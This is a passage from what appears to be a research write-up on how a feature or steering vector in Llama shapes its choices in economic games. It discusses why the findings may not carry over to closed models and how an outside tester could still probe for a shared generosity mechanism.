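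These findings may not hold for GPT-5.4 or another closed model. The features belong to one set of weights, and a model with different training may divide money in the same way for other reasons, as Imitator and Weigher do. The measurements also came from Llama's next-token probabilities, without any written reasoning, while many current models reason at length before they choose. An outside tester cannot repeat the whole procedure on a closed model, though its owner could.

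An outside tester can still check whether the words "generous" and "selfish" move a closed model's gifts, investments and minimum acceptable offers in the same directions as the vector moved Llama's. If they do, a shared mechanism becomes somewhat more plausible, but the model could just as well be working out separately in each game what a generous or selfish player would do.
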